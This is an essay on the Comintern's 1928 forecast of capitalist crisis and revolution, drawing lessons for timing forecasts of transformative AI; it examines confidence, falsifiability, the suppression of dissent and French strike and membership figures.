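# The Comintern's 1928 Forecast of Capitalist Crisis and Revolution, and What It Teaches About Predicting When Transformative AI Will Arrive

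## The Comintern and the elements of a timing forecast

The Communist International, or Comintern, was the Moscow-led organisation of the world's communist parties from 1919 to 1943. In 1928 it announced that capitalism had entered a "third period" of mounting crisis, which would bring wars and revolutionary struggles, and its member parties chose their tactics accordingly. A severe economic crisis began the following year. The revolution did not come, and in Germany the Nazis took power in 1933.

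Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters now make similar forecasts about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, and others plan around those dates. The Comintern's forecast is a well-documented case of people predicting when a huge social change would come, acting on that prediction, and then having to explain what happened. Its error is not evidence that the AI dates are too early. No published work appears to compare the two in detail, so the parallels between them are open to argument.

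### How the Comintern worked

Lenin, whose Bolshevik party had taken power in Russia in 1917, convened the Comintern's founding congress in Moscow in March 1919. He wanted a successor to the Second International that could give orders to its member parties. The Second International had been a loose federation of socialist parties, and it fell apart in August 1914 when most of them backed their own governments in the First World War.

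A party that wished to join the Comintern had to accept its *Conditions for Joining Communist International* (1920), usually called the Twenty-one Conditions. It had to remove reformists from responsible posts, build an illegal organisation beside its legal one, and carry out every resolution of the Executive Committee of the Communist International (ECCI), which set policy between congresses. The Comintern justified this discipline partly with a forecast. According to the third condition, the class struggle in almost every country of Europe and America was "entering the phase of civil war", and the twelfth and sixteenth give civil war as the reason for central command.

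The 1928 congress tightened the rules when it adopted the *Constitution and Rules of the Communist International* (1929). The ECCI could now annul the decisions of a national party's congress and expel an entire party. Its envoys could attend any party meeting and speak against the national leadership. A party needed the ECCI's consent to hold a congress, and so did any elected leader who wanted to resign early. A party could appeal to the World Congress but had to obey in the meantime, and the World Congress, which was supposed to meet every two years, did not meet again until 1935. Members could debate a question until the leadership decided it, but then had to carry out the decision even if they disagreed. A national leader who saw that events at home were contradicting Moscow's forecast therefore had little freedom to act on what he saw.

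Grigory Zinoviev, an old associate of Lenin's, presided over the Comintern until 1926. Nikolai Bukharin, the Bolsheviks' leading theorist, was then its most important figure until Joseph Stalin turned against him in 1928. The Russian and allied soviet delegations had only 13 per cent of the votes at the 1921 congress (Riddell 2020, *The Comintern's Great Turn of 1920-21*), but the Russians controlled the Comintern because the Soviet treasury paid many of its bills and because they had the prestige of having made a revolution. In November 1922, for example, the congress was split over what its programme should contain. Five Russian leaders met separately and settled the matter, and the congress passed their decision as its own resolution (Vatlin 1998, *The Programme Discussion in the Communist International*).

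The Comintern competed for workers' loyalty with the social democrats, the reformist socialist parties such as Germany's SPD and Britain's Labour Party. Both movements came out of the Second International. Communists regarded support for the First World War as a betrayal, while social democrats such as the German theorist Karl Kautsky held that socialism without democracy would end in a dictatorship of terror. The conflict also turned violent in Germany, where an SPD-led government put down a rising in Berlin in January 1919 and its troops murdered the communist leaders Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht. In the seventeenth of its Twenty-one Conditions, the Comintern declared war on the social democratic parties along with the whole "bourgeois world". Yet any revolution in the West would need the millions of workers who were loyal to those parties.

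### Expectations of revolution, 1919–1927

The earliest forecasts gave short and surprisingly exact timelines. In the first issue of the movement's journal, *The Communist International* (1919), Zinoviev counted three soviet republics, in Russia, Hungary and Bavaria, and thought there might be six or more by the time the article was in print. He called Communist victory in Germany "inevitable". He wrote that it could "safely be predicted" that in a year people would begin to forget there had ever been a struggle for communism in Europe, "because by that time all Europe will be Communist". He allowed that capitalism might last a couple of years longer in England and a number of years in America. By August 1919 the Bavarian and Hungarian republics had both fallen.

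As the second congress approached, a German professor found the article and pointed out that the forecast year was over. Zinoviev (1920), in *Zinoviev on World Revolution*, admitted from the platform that "we went too far in our hopes" and offered a new figure of two or even three years. He also remembered his first forecast as milder than it had been. He recalled saying, in his enthusiasm, that "maybe" a year would be enough, but the English text of 1919 has "safely" instead.

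By the third congress, in June 1921, the Red Army had failed to take Warsaw, the occupation of the Italian factories had collapsed, and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) had lost the March Action, an armed rising it had begun on the advice of Moscow's envoys. Leon Trotsky, then the head of the Red Army, gave the opening report, *Report on the World Economic Crisis and the New Tasks* (Trotsky, 1921). He said that in 1919 the communists had believed victory was only months away, but that now it was "perhaps a matter of years". One reason for the longer estimate appears in the resolutions of the Comintern's *Third Congress of the Communist International*: the economy had boomed for about a year and a half after the war, at a time when a crisis had seemed inevitable.

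Trotsky concluded from this that there was no automatic link between economic crisis and revolution, a lesson that bears directly on the 1928 forecast. He argued that a crisis could just as well set a revolution back. The slump that began in 1907 had crushed a Russian workers' movement already exhausted by defeat, and the recovery of 1910–1912 had revived it.

Trotsky's reply to critics was less satisfactory. The Austrian socialist Otto Bauer had said that the failure of the forecast bankrupted the Comintern. Trotsky answered that nobody had made a bet, and that revolution could not be calculated like an astronomical event because people had to carry it out. That is true, and anyone who forecasts an event while trying to bring it about is in an awkward position. But his answer also means that no number of missed dates could refute the forecast, because each miss could be explained by people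 not yet having done their part. Trotsky also continued to make dated predictions. He thought Britain and the United States would go to war in 1923 or 1924, and he ruled out a new capitalist upsurge in the years ahead. The war never happened, and within four years the Comintern was debating capitalism's recovery.

The 1921 congress corrected the Comintern's course. It rejected the "theory of the offensive", the idea that a communist party should keep attacking to rouse the workers, and adopted the slogan "To the masses". Late that year the ECCI endorsed the united front, joint action with social democrats for limited aims. But Riddell shows that the congress approved the ECCI's record without reservation and hardly discussed what its envoys had done in Germany, which suggested that the ECCI was above criticism.

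Expectations stayed high. In 1922 Bukharin still believed, according to Vatlin, that the victory of world revolution was a question of some years and certainly not of decades. This was partly why he wanted to keep short-term demands out of the Comintern's programme: a party so near its final goal had little use for them. (The five Russian leaders, Bukharin among them, decided against him.)

The next test came in Germany in 1923. French troops occupied the Ruhr, the currency became worthless, and mass strikes brought down the government in August. Moscow's leaders, who had paid little attention until then, now agreed on an uprising. In a letter quoted in Balhorn's *The World Revolution That Wasn't*, Stalin wrote that victory would move "the centre of the world revolution from Moscow to Berlin". The KPD was to join the left-wing social democrats who governed Saxony and Thuringia, arm the workers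 there, and spread the fight nationwide. In October, the communists failed to win support for the plan at a conference of factory councils in Chemnitz and called off the uprising, but militants in Hamburg fought alone and lost.

Whether a revolution could have succeeded is still disputed. Hallas, writing as a Trotskyist in *The Comintern*, thinks it could have, and that the German leaders lost their nerve. Balhorn considers the cowardly leadership a myth that suited everyone in Moscow, where nobody wanted the blame for such a miscalculation. The evidence for mass support is thinner than Hallas allows. The KPD had planned national demonstrations for July, which Hallas himself regards as a practical test of the balance of forces, but cancelled them on Moscow's advice. The Comintern's conclusion mattered more than who was right. It decided that the situation had been ripe and the leaders had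 failed, so it saw no need to revise its forecast.

After 1923 capitalism partly recovered, which the Comintern called "stabilisation". This was the main subject of the ECCI's enlarged plenum in 1925, one of the meetings Zinoviev called "small world congresses", as Links' *The Communist movement at a crossroads* notes. The journal *The Communist International* (1925) admitted that the member parties had not studied the question beforehand. The tone was now more cautious. In *Speech at 5th Plenum of Enlarged ECCI*, Zinoviev (1925) said, "We must handle conceptions of time very carefully", and added that even Marx and Lenin had made mistakes about them. A year later, in *Report to the 6th Enlarged Plenum of ECCI*, Zinoviev (1926) said the Comintern's work rested on two possible views of the tempo of revolution, which is close to how a modern forecaster would begin. Bukharin (1925) conceded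 less. In *The Stabilization of Capitalism, the Second International and Ourselves*, he called the recovery "extremely relative" and pointed to unrest in China, war in Morocco and a working class beginning to stir in England. In late 1926 he began to speak of a third period, in which stabilisation would undermine itself.

### The terms of a timing forecast

A timing forecast is a claim about when an event will happen. Suppose a couple put their flat up for sale on 1 January and ask an estate agent when it will sell. The agent could say "June". A fuller answer would spread probability over dates, with a 10 per cent chance of a sale by the end of March, 50 per cent by the end of June, 75 per cent by the end of September and 85 per cent by the end of the year. The other 15 per cent covers later sales and the chance that the flat never sells.

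The end of June is the agent's median date, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is easily mistaken for a promise, but on these figures the couple have an even chance of still owning the flat in July and a one in four chance of still owning it in October. A second agent might give 5 per cent by the end of May, 50 per cent by the end of June and 95 per cent by the end of July. Both forecasts have the same median, but only the second is narrow enough for a client to sensibly book a removal van for August.

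The agent might also say, "If a buyer has a mortgage approved by the end of April, there is an 80 per cent chance of a sale by the end of June." This is a conditional forecast, a forecast of one event on the assumption that another happens first. The agent has not said how likely the approval is. The forecast is tested only if a buyer gets a mortgage approved in time. If the sale then falls through, that counts against the agent's view of how mortgages lead to sales, even if the agent correctly predicted the approval.

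The word "sold" is also ambiguous. An accepted offer, a signed contract and the handover of the keys can be months apart, and an agent who had promised a sale in June could point to whichever came first. A resolution criterion is the test, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. Here the test might be whether the buyers have received the keys.

Zinoviev's 1919 forecast specified a place and a date, and it was clear enough for a hostile professor to check. Trotsky's "perhaps a matter of years" has no median and no latest date, but Bukharin's "some years" but not "decades" sets a vague outer limit.

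### Five questions for every forecast

The same five questions apply to the Comintern and the AI forecasters: what they predicted and by when, how sure they were, which steps the prediction depended on, what evidence would have counted against it, and what people staked on it.

Establishing what a forecast predicts, and by when, requires separating events that the forecaster has treated as one. An economic crisis is a different event from a revolution, just as an AI system becoming able to do a job is different from the economy changing because of it. Confidence is harder to judge because nobody in the Comintern gave numbers. Readers have to infer it from words like "inevitable", "safely" and "perhaps", which come from speeches and articles meant to rally supporters and so may overstate what the speaker privately believed.

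Dividing a forecast into steps shows where it went wrong. Revolution in the West needed an economic breakdown, then workers who turned against the existing order, then a communist party they would follow, and finally a seizure of power. After the war, the expected breakdown was late. In Germany in 1923, the breakdown came in full, but a later step failed. These errors need different corrections, and a forecaster who only moves the predicted date back corrects neither of them.

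It is best to decide beforehand what would count against a forecast, because people can nearly always explain a failure afterwards by blaming the boom, the leaders or the treachery of the social democrats. A forecast can deserve action even when it is probably wrong, if being caught unprepared would be bad enough. A party that expected revolution in twenty years and met it in two would also have suffered for its mistake. It therefore matters whether people can undo what they did because of a forecast, and how many of them had to do the same thing at once. In the Comintern of 1928, a single decision in Moscow could commit every communist party in the world to the same course of action.

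## The 1928 forecast and how certain its authors were

The Comintern's Sixth Congress, which met in Moscow from 17 July to 1 September 1928, bound every communist party to one forecast. The delegates adopted theses on the international situation, which Bukharin had drafted and other Russian leaders had amended, and a Programme that was to guide the movement for years. Both texts contain parts of the forecast.

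### From rising output to revolution

The Communist International's *Theses on the International Situation* (1928) divides the years since the First World War into three periods. The first was a revolutionary crisis that ended with the defeat in Germany in 1923, and the second was a partial stabilisation. In the third, which had now begun, capitalist output was passing its pre-war level. The argument starts from this growth. Technology was advancing quickly and firms were combining into cartels and trusts, but markets were contracting, so factories that could make more and more goods were competing for too few buyers. According to the Programme, markets were contracting because the war had shrunk Europe's home markets, Soviet Russia had left the capitalist economy, and monopolies already held the main sources of raw materials.

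The delegates concluded from this that wars and social conflict would follow. They said the third period was "inevitably giving rise" to a new series of wars between the capitalist powers, against the Soviet Union, and between colonial peoples and the empires that ruled them. It was also leading to "gigantic class battles", since employers competing for customers would press harder on their workers, and the state would take the employers' side. The delegates also thought it inevitable that these struggles would make stabilisation "still more precarious" and bring a "severe intensification of the general crisis of capitalism".

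The Comintern used "general crisis" to mean capitalism's long decline, which it dated from the world war and which could include good years as well as bad. A slump would be one symptom of this decline. The passage therefore does not quite predict the depression that began in 1929, and it does not predict that any revolution will succeed.

The Programme goes further, saying that the contradictions of the world economy, the deepening general crisis and an armed attack on the Soviet Union lead "with iron necessity to a tremendous revolutionary explosion". The explosion would bury capitalism in "a number of so-called civilized countries" and set off victorious revolutions in the colonies.

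Bukharin was a little more careful when he answered the delegates' questions. He said revolutionary situations in Europe were "possible and even probable, even without war", and "absolutely inevitable" if war came. This conditional forecast, with its two levels of confidence, was the closest anyone at the congress came to how a modern forecaster would put it. But the condition made little difference in practice, because the congress also held that war was inevitable, which implied that revolution was too.

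Much of the forecast was about war, and the delegates adopted a further seventy-six theses on that subject. They expected the capitalist powers to attack the Soviet Union, and the two strongest, Britain and America, to fight each other. Bukharin called the antagonism between these two "the axis of all the contradictions between the imperialist states" (Carr, 1976, *Foundations of a Planned Economy*). Trotsky had expected an Anglo-American war by 1924, and the Comintern made the same prediction without giving a year.

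### A certainty without a date

Neither the theses nor the Programme gives any dates. People often summarise the forecast as one of capitalism's imminent collapse, which the texts only partly support. The Programme describes the capitalist system as "approaching its final collapse" and the symptoms of a new revolutionary tide as "unmistakable". But the theses attribute many workers' continued support for the social democrats to "the slow rate of development of the capitalist crisis". Carr notes that in March 1928 a follower of Bukharin could still write in the Russian party's journal that it was "radically wrong" to think western capitalism was on the verge of breakdown.

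A forecast of revolution with no date cannot be proved wrong just because no revolution has happened yet. Suppose a reader in 1928 thinks the Comintern and a sceptic are equally likely to be right, and the sceptic expects no revolution in the West at all. If the Comintern had put the chance of revolution within five years at 80 per cent, it would have given five years without one a 20 per cent chance, while the sceptic gave them 100 per cent. After five such years, the reader's confidence in the Comintern should fall from one in two to one in six. Because the Comintern gave no date, it did not say how likely five years without revolution were, and the reader cannot make this calculation.

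The wording was loose in other ways. Nobody specified how large a class battle had to be to count as gigantic, or how to measure whether stabilisation had become more precarious. Economic growth could not count against the forecast, because Bukharin argued that capitalism's success, with its better machines and its "rationalisation" of factory work, sharpened its contradictions. A slump would count in the forecast's favour, and even defeats could be interpreted as support. In February 1929 Dmitry Manuilsky, one of the Comintern's leading officials, put the word "defeated" in quotation marks when he wrote about the Chinese revolution and the British general strike of 1926. He argued that together they had done far more to break up capitalism than their failure had done to stabilise it.

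Some of the predicted wars eventually came. The capitalist powers fought each other from 1939, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and by 1949 communists governed much of Eastern Europe and all of mainland China. A loyal reader of the Programme could have taken these events as confirmation, even though Britain and America had fought on the same side and no revolution had succeeded in Western Europe. But a communist party choosing its tactics in 1929 needed to know what was likely in the next two or three years, and the congress had given it only a vague sense of that.

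### The dispute over stabilisation

Every faction at the congress thought capitalism was unsound, but they disagreed about how firm its recovery was and what would end it.

Bukharin took capitalism's recovery seriously. He described technical progress in the United States as close to a technical revolution, and he expected capitalism to break down mainly through conflicts between states. The theses note that Germany had rebuilt its economy with American credit. This made Germany vulnerable, since the lenders might stop lending, but the delegates used it mainly to explain why German foreign policy was turning away from Moscow.

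Carr lists four objections to the draft theses from Stalin, who was by then also fighting Bukharin over industry and the peasantry at home. Stalin complained that Bukharin had made it appear that stabilisation was holding its ground, and had not made clear that the struggle against social democracy included its left wing. He also complained that Bukharin had overlooked the "conciliators", communists who were unwilling to join in attacks on the party's right, and had neglected the need for "iron discipline". Only the first objection concerns the state of the world, and the rest concern whom to fight and how hard. The Comintern published neither Bukharin's draft nor the amended version he presented to the congress, so readers of the final text could not tell how much of its confidence was his.

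The fullest economic evidence came from Eugen Varga, the Hungarian economist who wrote the Comintern's annual reports on the world economy. Varga (1928), in *Trois contributions au VIe Congrès mondial de l'Internationale Communiste*, argued that a new kind of unemployment had appeared. Unemployment among German trade unionists averaged 2.3 per cent between 1907 and 1913, but almost 12 per cent between 1924 and 1927, which were years of recovery. In Britain the rate was 2 per cent in 1913 and had been at least 10 per cent for six years. In the United States, farming, mining, manufacturing and transport together employed 7 per cent fewer people in 1925 than in 1919 and produced 20 per cent more, so output per worker rose by 29 per cent.

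Varga argued that technology was advancing faster than the market was growing. In the past, the market had grown fast enough to re-employ workers replaced by machines, partly because peasants who had produced for themselves were starting to sell their crops and buy factory goods. A country can go through that change only once, and American farmers already sold between 80 and 90 per cent of what they produced. American industry exported no more than 6 per cent of its output. Workers who lost their jobs to machines would therefore stay unemployed, and the great powers would fight harder for markets abroad.

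This is a causal argument supported by figures, but the American part is weaker than it looks. Varga left out shops, offices and most other services, so a fall in his total does not show that the missing workers were unemployed, since some may have found jobs in shops.

Varga was also unusually careful about what he concluded from unemployment. When the German delegate Fritz Heckert cited it as proof that capitalism was not recovering, Varga told him that this was quite wrong, because business could be excellent for the capitalists while masses of people had no work. He had called 1927 the capitalists' best year since the war. He also did not think that unemployment simply made workers more militant. He thought it would add to their anger in a struggle for power, but it crippled ordinary trade unions, and the British miners' union had lost over a third of its members in two years.

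The German delegation wanted to write Varga's theory into the Programme, but he advised against it. He said capitalism might stabilize for a time in China and India, which together had half the world's population. He thought this improbable but could not rule it out, and if it happened, the sudden growth of the market would make the new unemployment disappear for a while. He recommended putting the theory in the theses instead, because they were easier to change. Varga had said in advance what would count against his own forecast, and hardly anyone else in the Comintern did so.

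Stalin's allies drew most of their evidence from politics. Ernst Thälmann, the leader of the KPD, cited the British general strike, the Chinese revolution, a wave of strikes, the 1927 workers' rising in Vienna and the worldwide campaign for Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts had executed. He concluded to great applause that "capitalist stabilization is rotting away". These events showed that many people were angry, but the general strike, the Chinese revolution and the Vienna rising had all failed. Thälmann's colleague Hermann Remmele pointed to the German election of May 1928, in which the KPD's vote had risen from 2.7 million to 3.2 million since 1924. But the SPD's vote had risen from 7.8 million to 9.1 million over the same period, so if German workers were moving left, most of them were choosing the social democrats. Vissarion Lominadze, who also criticized Varga,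 answered his analysis of unemployment partly with quotations from Marx.

It is harder to establish how sure these people were in private. Many delegates opposed the new line in commissions and delegation meetings but rarely said so in the full sessions, where convention barred open attacks on Bukharin and his critics could only hint at their objections. The Italian leader Palmiro Togliatti ended a speech with Goethe's supposed last words, "More light!", and said that the vanguard of the working class could not fight in darkness. Carr found that two of the most pointed passages are missing from the Comintern's printed record. According to an unsigned letter in Trotsky's papers, Togliatti said privately that at the congress "it is impossible to speak the truth". The letter is second-hand evidence from an opposition archive, but it fits what he said in his speech. The word "inevitably" in the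 theses was negotiated, and it probably overstates what several of the negotiators believed.

### The Tenth Plenum, July 1929

The ECCI held its tenth plenum from 3 to 19 July 1929. *The Tenth Plenum of the E.C.C.I* (1929), an editorial in *The Communist International*, gave the meeting the task of deciding how far experience had justified the decisions of the previous year's congress. The editorial's next paragraph places many of the doubters "on the other side of the barricades", so expressing doubt was already unsafe. The plenum concluded that events had "fully and entirely" confirmed the congress's analysis, according to the documents Degras collected in *The Communist International 1919-1943*.

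The Tenth Plenum also expanded the forecast. In a speech printed in International Press Correspondence's *Tenth Plenum of the E.C.C.I* (1929), Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest lieutenant, said that the congress had spoken only of a general swing to the left among workers, but that the plenum could and must "categorically declare" that a new revolutionary revival was under way.

Molotov cited as evidence a lockout in the Ruhr, a general strike in Łódź, textile strikes in northern France and Bombay, and a farm labourers' strike in Czechoslovakia. He put most weight on Berlin, where police under a social democratic chief had fired on a banned communist demonstration on May Day and killed twenty-five people. Heinz Neumann of the KPD reported that some members still thought 1926 had been the more revolutionary year. Molotov replied that no current conflict mattered as much as the British general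 strike had, but that strike had stayed isolated, whereas unrest was now spreading through many countries at once. His reply has some merit, since a revolution across Europe would need many countries to move together. But he gave no similar list for earlier years, so his list could not show that unrest was rising.

Other figures presented at the same meeting suggested the opposite. Osip Piatnitsky, who ran the Comintern's organisation, reported that between 1925 and 1929 the Czechoslovak party had shrunk from 139,000 members to 81,500 and the French party from 68,000 to 46,000. The British party had gone from 10,700 in 1926 to 4,000. The KPD had roughly held its numbers, but with high turnover. The forecast depended on workers becoming angry and then following the communists, and the Comintern's own membership figures were discouraging on the second point.

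Molotov would not predict when a revolutionary situation would arise. He said that "prophesying is not the business of Communists" and that they should not waste time on where and when it would happen. He conceded that they could not yet claim to be on the eve of an insurrection, but said the explosion was "certainly not in the dim and distant future". When the moment came, he said, the revival was bound to turn into a revolutionary situation "unexpectedly and by some outside impulse". He also said that the movement had entered revolutionary events "with both feet", a phrase that Trotsky soon turned against him. These statements conveyed urgency but gave no one a way to check it, since the absence of warning signs was no reason to relax if the change was to come unexpectedly.

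The plenum judged the economy better than its critics did. It declared the American slogan of "prosperity" bankrupt three months before the Wall Street crash. Jay Lovestone, the leader of the American party, had argued that the United States was in an exceptional position, and the Comintern had expelled him. Angelo Tasca, an Italian who used the name Serra, had written in March 1929 that to call German stabilisation rotten was to shut one's eyes to the facts, a judgement that looked foolish within two years. The hard-liners were right that the boom was fragile, but they wrongly treated this as evidence about what workers would do when it ended, even though Trotsky had told the Comintern in 1921 that a crisis could set a revolution back.

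Varga, who had done more than anyone to document the fragility, spent the plenum defending himself. He had proposed two amendments. The first would have changed the claim that capitalism was lowering workers' standard of living to say that it was lowering their share of what they produced. The second described the Young Plan, a new settlement of Germany's war reparations, as an attempt to bridge the powers' differences for a time, since none of the main powers thought it expedient to go to war at the time.

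Molotov answered that if the Young Plan could bridge those differences even temporarily, the social democrats would be right about imperialism and the communists wrong. Remmele asked what would become of the third period if Varga were right. The Bulgarian delegate Vasil Kolarov added that, on Varga's view, the revolutionary crisis would be a long way off. All three speakers rejected Varga's findings because the findings were awkward for the forecast, and in these replies they gave no reason to think he was mistaken.

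In Degras's summary of his reply, Varga conceded some points about the general position of the working class but insisted that, according to the statistics, employed workers were no worse off. He then listed the signs of a coming crisis: the gap between what industry could produce and what it could sell, the amount of stock exchange gambling, and the trouble already visible in farming and international credit. He said the worst kind of opportunist was an economist who kept quiet about his conclusions for fear of being accused of deviation. Molotov and the Finnish leader Otto Kuusinen then repeated their criticisms.

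### How doubt became an offence

The 1928 congress had named the "right deviation" as the main danger inside the communist parties. The label covered members who were too cautious about revolution or too friendly to social democrats, and its scope was at first open to argument. In November 1928 Jules Humbert-Droz, a Swiss member of the Comintern's secretariat, argued that the big strikes were happening while the capitalist economy and state were growing stronger. He added that words like "rotten" appeared nowhere in the congress's theses. He was right about the theses, although the Programme does call stabilisation "partial, temporary, and rotten". In Germany, Ernst Meyer asked how Thälmann could say that stabilisation was more rotten in 1928 than in 1926. The question was fair, because nobody had proposed a way to measure rottenness. International Press Correspondence shows Molotov quoting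 both men at the plenum as examples of opportunism. He said that anyone who denied the revolutionary revival was a philistine, and that anyone who denied that higher forms of struggle were now the movement's real problem was a "rotten, pitiable" reformist.

Bukharin stopped visiting the Comintern's offices in November 1928, and officials told a visiting American communist, Bertram Wolfe, that he was ill or on holiday. Carr recounts that when Wolfe eventually met him, Bukharin said he was too ill to be chairman "by a vote of five to four". The Russian party took him off Comintern work in April 1929, and in July the plenum removed him from the ECCI's presidium. A wrong forecast was among the main charges in its resolution, which also accused him of trying to ally with former Trotskyists. Bukharin thought that capitalism was becoming better organised within each country while competition continued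 between countries. The plenum condemned this view for denying that stabilisation was growing shakier, which it said "inevitably" led to denying the new revolutionary tide. It also accused him of "preaching pessimism".

Keeping doubts private did not protect members. The plenum ruled that conciliators would be expelled unless they broke openly with the right, fought it "not merely in words but in deeds", and submitted to every decision. Togliatti, who had called for more open debate a year earlier, complained that Humbert-Droz's silence at the plenum was very loud, and closed the meeting by announcing a new revolutionary surge. He may have changed his mind, but once members could be expelled for doubting, a delegate's public confidence was no longer evidence of what he thought. The leaders in Moscow had lost one of their best ways of finding out whether they were wrong.

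The Comintern also punished people whose judgement proved better than its own. After the plenum the ECCI wrote to the Swedish party that the idea of Sweden staying neutral in a future war was "nothing but a pseudo-fascist legend", but Sweden did stay neutral throughout the Second World War. The ECCI then deposed the party's majority leadership for opportunism, and the party split, with 7,500 members staying in the Comintern and 5,400 leaving.

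The issue was more serious in Poland. The plenum had completed the turn to "class against class", the tactic of refusing all agreements with social democratic leaders and fighting them as enemies. It justified this with the doctrine of social fascism, the claim that social democracy was turning into a form of fascism. A Polish communist named Stefański objected that fascists were attacking parliamentary democracy, which the socialist party depended on, so the socialists really were resisting them. Degras records that he recanted and that the Polish party removed his ally Wera Kostrzewa from its central committee, four years before the Nazis banned Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD).

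Wall Street crashed in October 1929. In December the Comintern's journal, *The Communist International*, published an article by Varga titled "The International Exchange Crash-Forerunner of the Approaching Economic Crisis". The leading article in the same issue declared the Russian party's right wing bankrupt.

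## France and Britain, 1928–1932: was the working class moving left?

The Wall Street crash supported only the economic part of the Comintern's forecast. The claim that workers were turning against capitalism and towards the communist parties needed separate evidence, and much of it was already in print. Governments published strike and election figures, and the Comintern's own officials reported each party's membership.

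In December 1929 and January 1930, Trotsky examined this evidence for France. The Russian party had expelled him in 1927, and the Soviet government had deported him in early 1929. He was writing from the Turkish island of Prinkipo as the leader of a small opposition that hoped to win the communist parties back from Stalin, so he had strong reason to want the Comintern to be wrong. In *The “Third Period” of the Comintern’s Mistakes*, Trotsky (1930) complained that French communist leaders recited the "radicalization of the masses" like a catechism, when it was "a question of fact". France was a reasonable place to check, since the Comintern had ranked it with Germany and Poland at the head of the revolutionary revival.

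### Ten years of French strikes

The French leaders relied mainly on strikes as evidence that workers were moving left. Trotsky agreed that strikes had become more frequent since 1927 but objected that the leaders never compared the new figures with those of earlier years. His official statistics ended in 1925, so for 1928 and 1929 he used figures from the communist press, which he suspected were exaggerated. He estimated 400,000 to 450,000 strikers in each of those two years.

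*L'Humanité*, the French party's daily paper, printed newer official figures on 7 January 1930. Two days later, Trotsky (1930) corrected his estimates in *A Necessary Supplement*. The table compares those official figures with later counts from *Streiks und Aussperrungen im Ausland*, a survey of strikes and lockouts abroad in the German statistical yearbook for 1935.

| Year | Strikers in France, official figures in Trotsky | Strikers in France, *Streiks und Aussperrungen im Ausland* |
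|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,211,000 | |
| 1920 | 1,462,000 | |
| 1921 | 452,000 | |
| 1922 | about 300,000 | |
| 1923 | 366,000 | |
| 1924 | 275,000 | |
| 1925 | 249,000 | |
| 1926 | 349,000 | |
| 1927 | 121,000 | 110,000 |
| 1928 | 223,000 | 204,000 |
| 1929 | | 240,000 |
| 1930 | | 582,000 |

The official count of French strikers in 1928 was about half of Trotsky's estimate, which strengthened his case. The Comintern proclaimed the third period that year, yet fewer French workers went on strike than in any other year since the war except 1927.

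*L'Humanité* still concluded that the movement was growing fast, because it put the number of strikers in 1929 at half a million, more than double the official 1928 figure. Trotsky pointed out that the paper was comparing its own generous count for 1929 with the government's stricter count for 1928. The yearbook's figures for the two years show a rise of about 18 per cent.

The big increase in strikers came in 1930, when the yearbook counted 582,000. Other counts for that year are much lower but also show a rise. This increase is the best evidence for the Comintern's view of France, but it came a year after the Tenth Plenum had declared the revival under way, and even the yearbook's figure is only 40 per cent of the number in 1920.

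Trotsky also noted that the largest group of strikers was now workers in textiles and other light industry, whereas just after the war it had been miners. Many belonged to no union, and many were immigrants who often spoke no French. The average strike involved about 400 people, compared with 800 in 1921. He took this as the beginning of a new cycle of struggle, and thought that if strikes spread to engineering and transport, it would show a decisive change of mood. Most of the strikers wanted higher wages because food prices had gone up, so he regarded their strikes as defensive. He also rejected the argument that a strike became political when the police attacked it, because American police regularly attacked strikes and nobody thought American workers were leading the world revolution.

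### Strikes and the economic upswing

Molotov had told the Tenth Plenum that the revival could rest only on capitalism's deepening crisis. Trotsky thought the French strikes had the opposite cause. French industry had been expanding for two years, some trades were short of workers, and the cost of living was rising. Workers are bolder when their factory is hiring than when it is laying people off, and in a slump employers can easily answer a strike with a lockout. In the British coalfields after the defeat of 1926, harsher exploitation had left the miners demoralised and scattered. Trotsky concluded that exploitation alone could not prove that workers were militant, and that employers might be squeezing them harder because nobody was resisting.

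Trotsky made the same distinction between kinds of crisis that he had made in 1921. Vassart, a communist in France's communist-led union federation, the CGTU, had argued that economic crises came every fourteen years before the war, so capitalism could not be safe for another forty. Trotsky replied that they had come about every eight and a half years, and that capitalism had survived eighteen of them, which was no evidence that the nineteenth or twentieth would bring it down.

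The error affected ordinary union work. Vassart called the French recovery "artificial", and another speaker said the textile industry was in crisis. Yet a group of metal firms in the north and east had just raised its dividend from 25 francs to 40. Workers who believed these speakers would have thought it hopeless to ask for more pay, and employers could quote the speakers as a reason to refuse.

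Strike figures from other countries mostly fit Trotsky's argument. Between 1929 and 1930, as the depression took hold, the number of strikers fell from 221,000 to 50,000 in Poland and by nearly a third in the United States. The number of American strikers reached 1.35 million in 1934, when the economy had begun to recover. But Spain had over four times as many strikers in 1930 as in 1929, as its dictatorship fell, and Belgium had seven times as many in 1932 as in 1931, in the middle of the depression. Trotsky had allowed for exceptions by saying that wars and sharp political or social crises could override the business cycle, which is sensible but makes his theory harder to refute.

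### Members, votes and the "red day"

If workers were moving towards communism, the French party should have been growing. Trotsky's figures showed it falling from 83,000 members in 1925 to 35,000 in 1929, but he took the last figure from a different official, a weakness like the one he found in *L'Humanité*. The figures Piatnitsky gave the Tenth Plenum showed a smaller fall, of about a third. Both sets of figures show the party shrinking, and it kept shrinking after strikes began to increase. The CGTU also lost 100,000 of its 475,000 members between 1926 and 1928.

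The Comintern usually answered that a party's influence could be much larger than its membership, so Trotsky looked at votes. The communists had won 875,000 in 1924 and 1,064,000 in 1928, when the socialists won almost 1.7 million. In the Paris municipal elections, the communist share rose from 18.9 to 21.8 per cent between 1925 and 1929, while the socialist share fell from 22.4 to 18.1 per cent. Trotsky accepted that this gain was real but thought it was local. At the next parliamentary election, in 1932, the communist vote fell to about 800,000.

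The Comintern also called on its parties to hold demonstrations and strikes against war on 1 August 1929. Degras quotes an article in its journal saying that the day would test the parties' fighting capacities. In France it was to be the climax of a campaign to "conquer the street". Tartakowsky (1993) writes in *Manifestations ouvrières et théories de la violence* that the French leaders wanted to provoke the police because they expected repression to radicalise workers faster. The government took the slogan for a call to insurrection, and its precautions worked far better than expected. *L'Humanité* claimed 50,000 demonstrators in Paris. Trotsky reckoned that this was fewer than half of the unionised workers and thought the provinces had done much worse.

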